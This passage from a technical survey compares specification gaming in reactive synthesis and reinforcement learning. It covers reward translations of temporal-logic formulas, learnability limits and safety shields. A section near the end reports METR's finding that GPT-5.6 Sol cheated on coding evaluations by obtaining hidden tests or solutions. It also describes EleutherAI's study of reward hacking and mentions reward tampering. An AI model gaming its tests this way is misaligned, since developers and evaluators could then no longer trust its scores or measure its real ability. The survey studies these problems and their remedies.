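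Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this translation can be unfaithful. A formula such as GF g depends on whether an event recurs forever, while the average reward depends on how often it occurs. They compare two policies, for which a reward of 1 per accepting transition gives these values:

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula | Average reward |
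|---|---|---|
| An accepting transition every ten steps, for certain | 1 | 0.1 |
| Half the time, an accepting transition at every step; otherwise none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In one worked example, the formula (G ¬b) ∧ (GF g) requires an agent in a small grid to avoid a blue cell and keep visiting green ones. One action guarantees this. A second, riskier action leads with probability p to a place where the agent earns reward faster. When p exceeds 1/2, the riskier action maximises the average reward, so the learner prefers it. The formula is correct, and the gap between objective and intent arises in translating it into a reward.

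In their other example, an agent starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid and must settle in either neighbouring cell without ever entering the opposite corner. It can rest or move, and a move takes it at random to one of the two adjacent cells. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But the translation rewards only one of the two acceptable cells, so the best policy under that reward leaves the other one to try for the rewarded cell, and risks entering the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, this policy succeeds with probability 2/3.

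Hahn and colleagues repair the translation by adding a final state to the model. After each accepting transition, the run jumps with a small probability 1 − ζ to this state, which is the only source of reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the final state almost surely, so the frequency of those transitions no longer matters. When ζ is close enough to 1, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

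The threshold depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know. One of their test models offers two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions along the way but none at the end, and the second has them only at the end, where they recur forever. Any ζ favours the second chain in theory, but after 20,000 training episodes of 80 steps each, the learner rated both chains equally good when ζ was low and satisfied the formula only half the time. It settled on the second chain when ζ was close to 1. But a high ζ makes rewards arrive very late, which requires long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) points out this problem and proposes a new form of reward shaping to reduce the delay.

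### Limits on translating and learning

Alur and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), prove that no discounted reward faithfully translates "eventually reach b" in all environments. An environment may have a quick route that occasionally fails and a slow one that always succeeds. If the slow route takes long enough, discounting makes its reward negligible.

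Average rewards can express "eventually reach b", but they can fail to express GF b, which requires b to recur forever. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards, that read only whether b holds at each step. For any such machine, there is an environment where one policy makes b recur forever but rarely, while another makes b frequent with a small risk of failure. The second policy earns a higher average reward, so the learner chooses it.

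*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) faithfully translates these objectives to average rewards by using a reward machine that also reads the environment's states and the agent's actions. The machine needs memory for tasks such as making a car visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depended only on the current move, a car that visited once would get the same long-run average as one that never visited. A machine that counts visits can give a reward only while the count is exactly one.

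Even with a faithful reward, it may be impossible to tell when a learner has trained enough. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a finite number of steps only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, such as a ∧ X a. This generally excludes formulas that use "always" or "eventually".

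Yang and colleagues give an example with two environments. In each, one action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal. Until one of these transitions occurs, the learner has no data to distinguish the environments, and the probability of observing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, a million steps give a chance of about 0.1%. Because the learner isn't given p, no number of steps is enough to support a guarantee. Yang and colleagues add that Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of this theorem. The 2024 translation is consistent with the theorem because its learning algorithm reaches an optimal policy only in the limit.

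A synthesis tool avoids this problem because the engineer specifies which transitions are possible. Learning algorithms can similarly regain a guarantee by making additional assumptions about the environment, but those assumptions may be wrong.

Researchers have also combined a formula and a reward in one learning problem, much as in quantitative synthesis. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) looks for the highest discounted reward among the policies most likely to satisfy a condition of the form "infinitely often". In one example, an agent chooses a or b at each step. Only a is rewarded, but b must occur infinitely often. The agent can always increase its reward by delaying the next b, so no policy is optimal, and the method finds nearly optimal ones instead. A learner with this objective has the same incentive to delay as the arbiter that gets more reward by granting less often.

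### Shields

A shield is a synthesized component that blocks any action that would violate a safety specification in temporal logic, while the learner pursues its reward. Shielding matters during training as well as afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that a learner has to explore by trying new actions, some of which could do harm on a real machine.

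The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), it needs only the specification, the inputs and outputs it monitors, and an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The paper describes the need for a model as the main drawback, but an unavoidable one. In most of its experiments, shielding also improved the learner's performance.

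A safety shield cannot make a learner do anything useful, because a robot that never moves breaks no safety rule. If the reward includes a small penalty for each movement, and the shield blocks the short routes to the goal, the learner may earn more reward by standing still than by taking a longer route, and the shield would not prevent this.

Adding a liveness requirement to the specification doesn't solve this by itself. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows exactly those actions that keep the system in the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy can still satisfy the whole specification. But a delivery robot can stay in that region forever without making a delivery.

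*Follow the STARs* (2025) notes that most existing shields enforce only safety, for which computing the most permissive shield is feasible. Its own framework also enforces liveness on already trained policies. It uses strategy templates, which compactly represent infinitely many winning strategies and identify where the system still has to make progress. The shield can then check from the history whether the learned policy is making that progress and intervene if it isn't. Such a shield would make an idle arbiter issue grants. But if its specification were G(r → F g), it would still allow a learned policy that alternates grants and ignores requests.

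### Language models that exploit their tests

Developers often judge a language model's programming by running its code against tests, which act as the specification. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

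METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks it obtained information about hidden tests or hidden solutions instead of solving the problem. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

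| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success measures something other than programming. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

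Some of the strategies in this case broke explicit rules, whereas a synthesized controller, even a degenerate one, never violates a rule in its specification while the assumptions hold. An instruction in the task is only one influence on a language model's behaviour. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

A weak test does not always lead to an exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how reward hacking emerges in training. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used do not readily generalise it from one coding problem to another. When they instead trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalised it much more readily. Whether a model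 exploits a flaw therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the test, which fits Skalse and colleagues' remark that a hackable reward by no means guarantees hacking.

Formal verification would close some of these loopholes. A model checker examines every possible run, so a circuit written by a language model, as in *Natural Synthesis*, cannot pass by handling only the tested cases. But if a developer trained a model using the checker's result as the reward, the careful arbiter and the alternating one would receive the same reward because both satisfy the specification.

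### Which remedies carry over

Examples of good behaviour help in both fields. OpenAI suggested that demonstrations by human players could have kept the boat on course, since nearly all players would try to finish the race. Synthesis from LTL formulas and example runs uses the same idea. In both cases, the examples have to cover the situations in which the stated objective leads to unintended behaviour.

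Explicit bans carry over less well to reinforcement learning. A synthesis tool discards every controller that breaks the rule against unrequested grants. In reinforcement learning, the same rule usually becomes a penalty, and the learner will break the rule if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. A shield can enforce the ban, but only where someone can model which actions break it. That is feasible for a robot in a grid but much harder for a program that can run arbitrary code.

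Checks for vacuity and well-separation are less conclusive without a model. An engineer can test a learned arbiter for vacuity by running it with no requests and seeing whether it keeps granting, but a finite experiment cannot prove that the grants will ever stop. Non-conflicting synthesis, the remedy for assumption falsification, is even harder to transfer to reinforcement learning because it relies on a complete game graph. The nearest counterpart to assumption falsification in reinforcement learning is reward tampering, in which the learner interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by tampering with a sensor. A learner that does this is often using a connection that no one put in the graph.

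Repairing an objective after seeing it fail works in both fields, but the guarantees are modest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to just two policies, the optimal one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. So if the optimal policy scores strictly higher than the reference under the repaired reward, it does at least as well as the reference under the true reward. This guarantee is far weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to replace the reference policy.

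Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, or else avoid optimising rewards. Limiting optimisation suits quantitative synthesis, where an engineer can set a threshold instead of asking for the maximum. It does not help plain synthesis, which already stops at the first correct controller. Limiting the size of controllers can even make the results of plain synthesis worse, since a bound of two states excludes the careful arbiter and keeps the alternating one.
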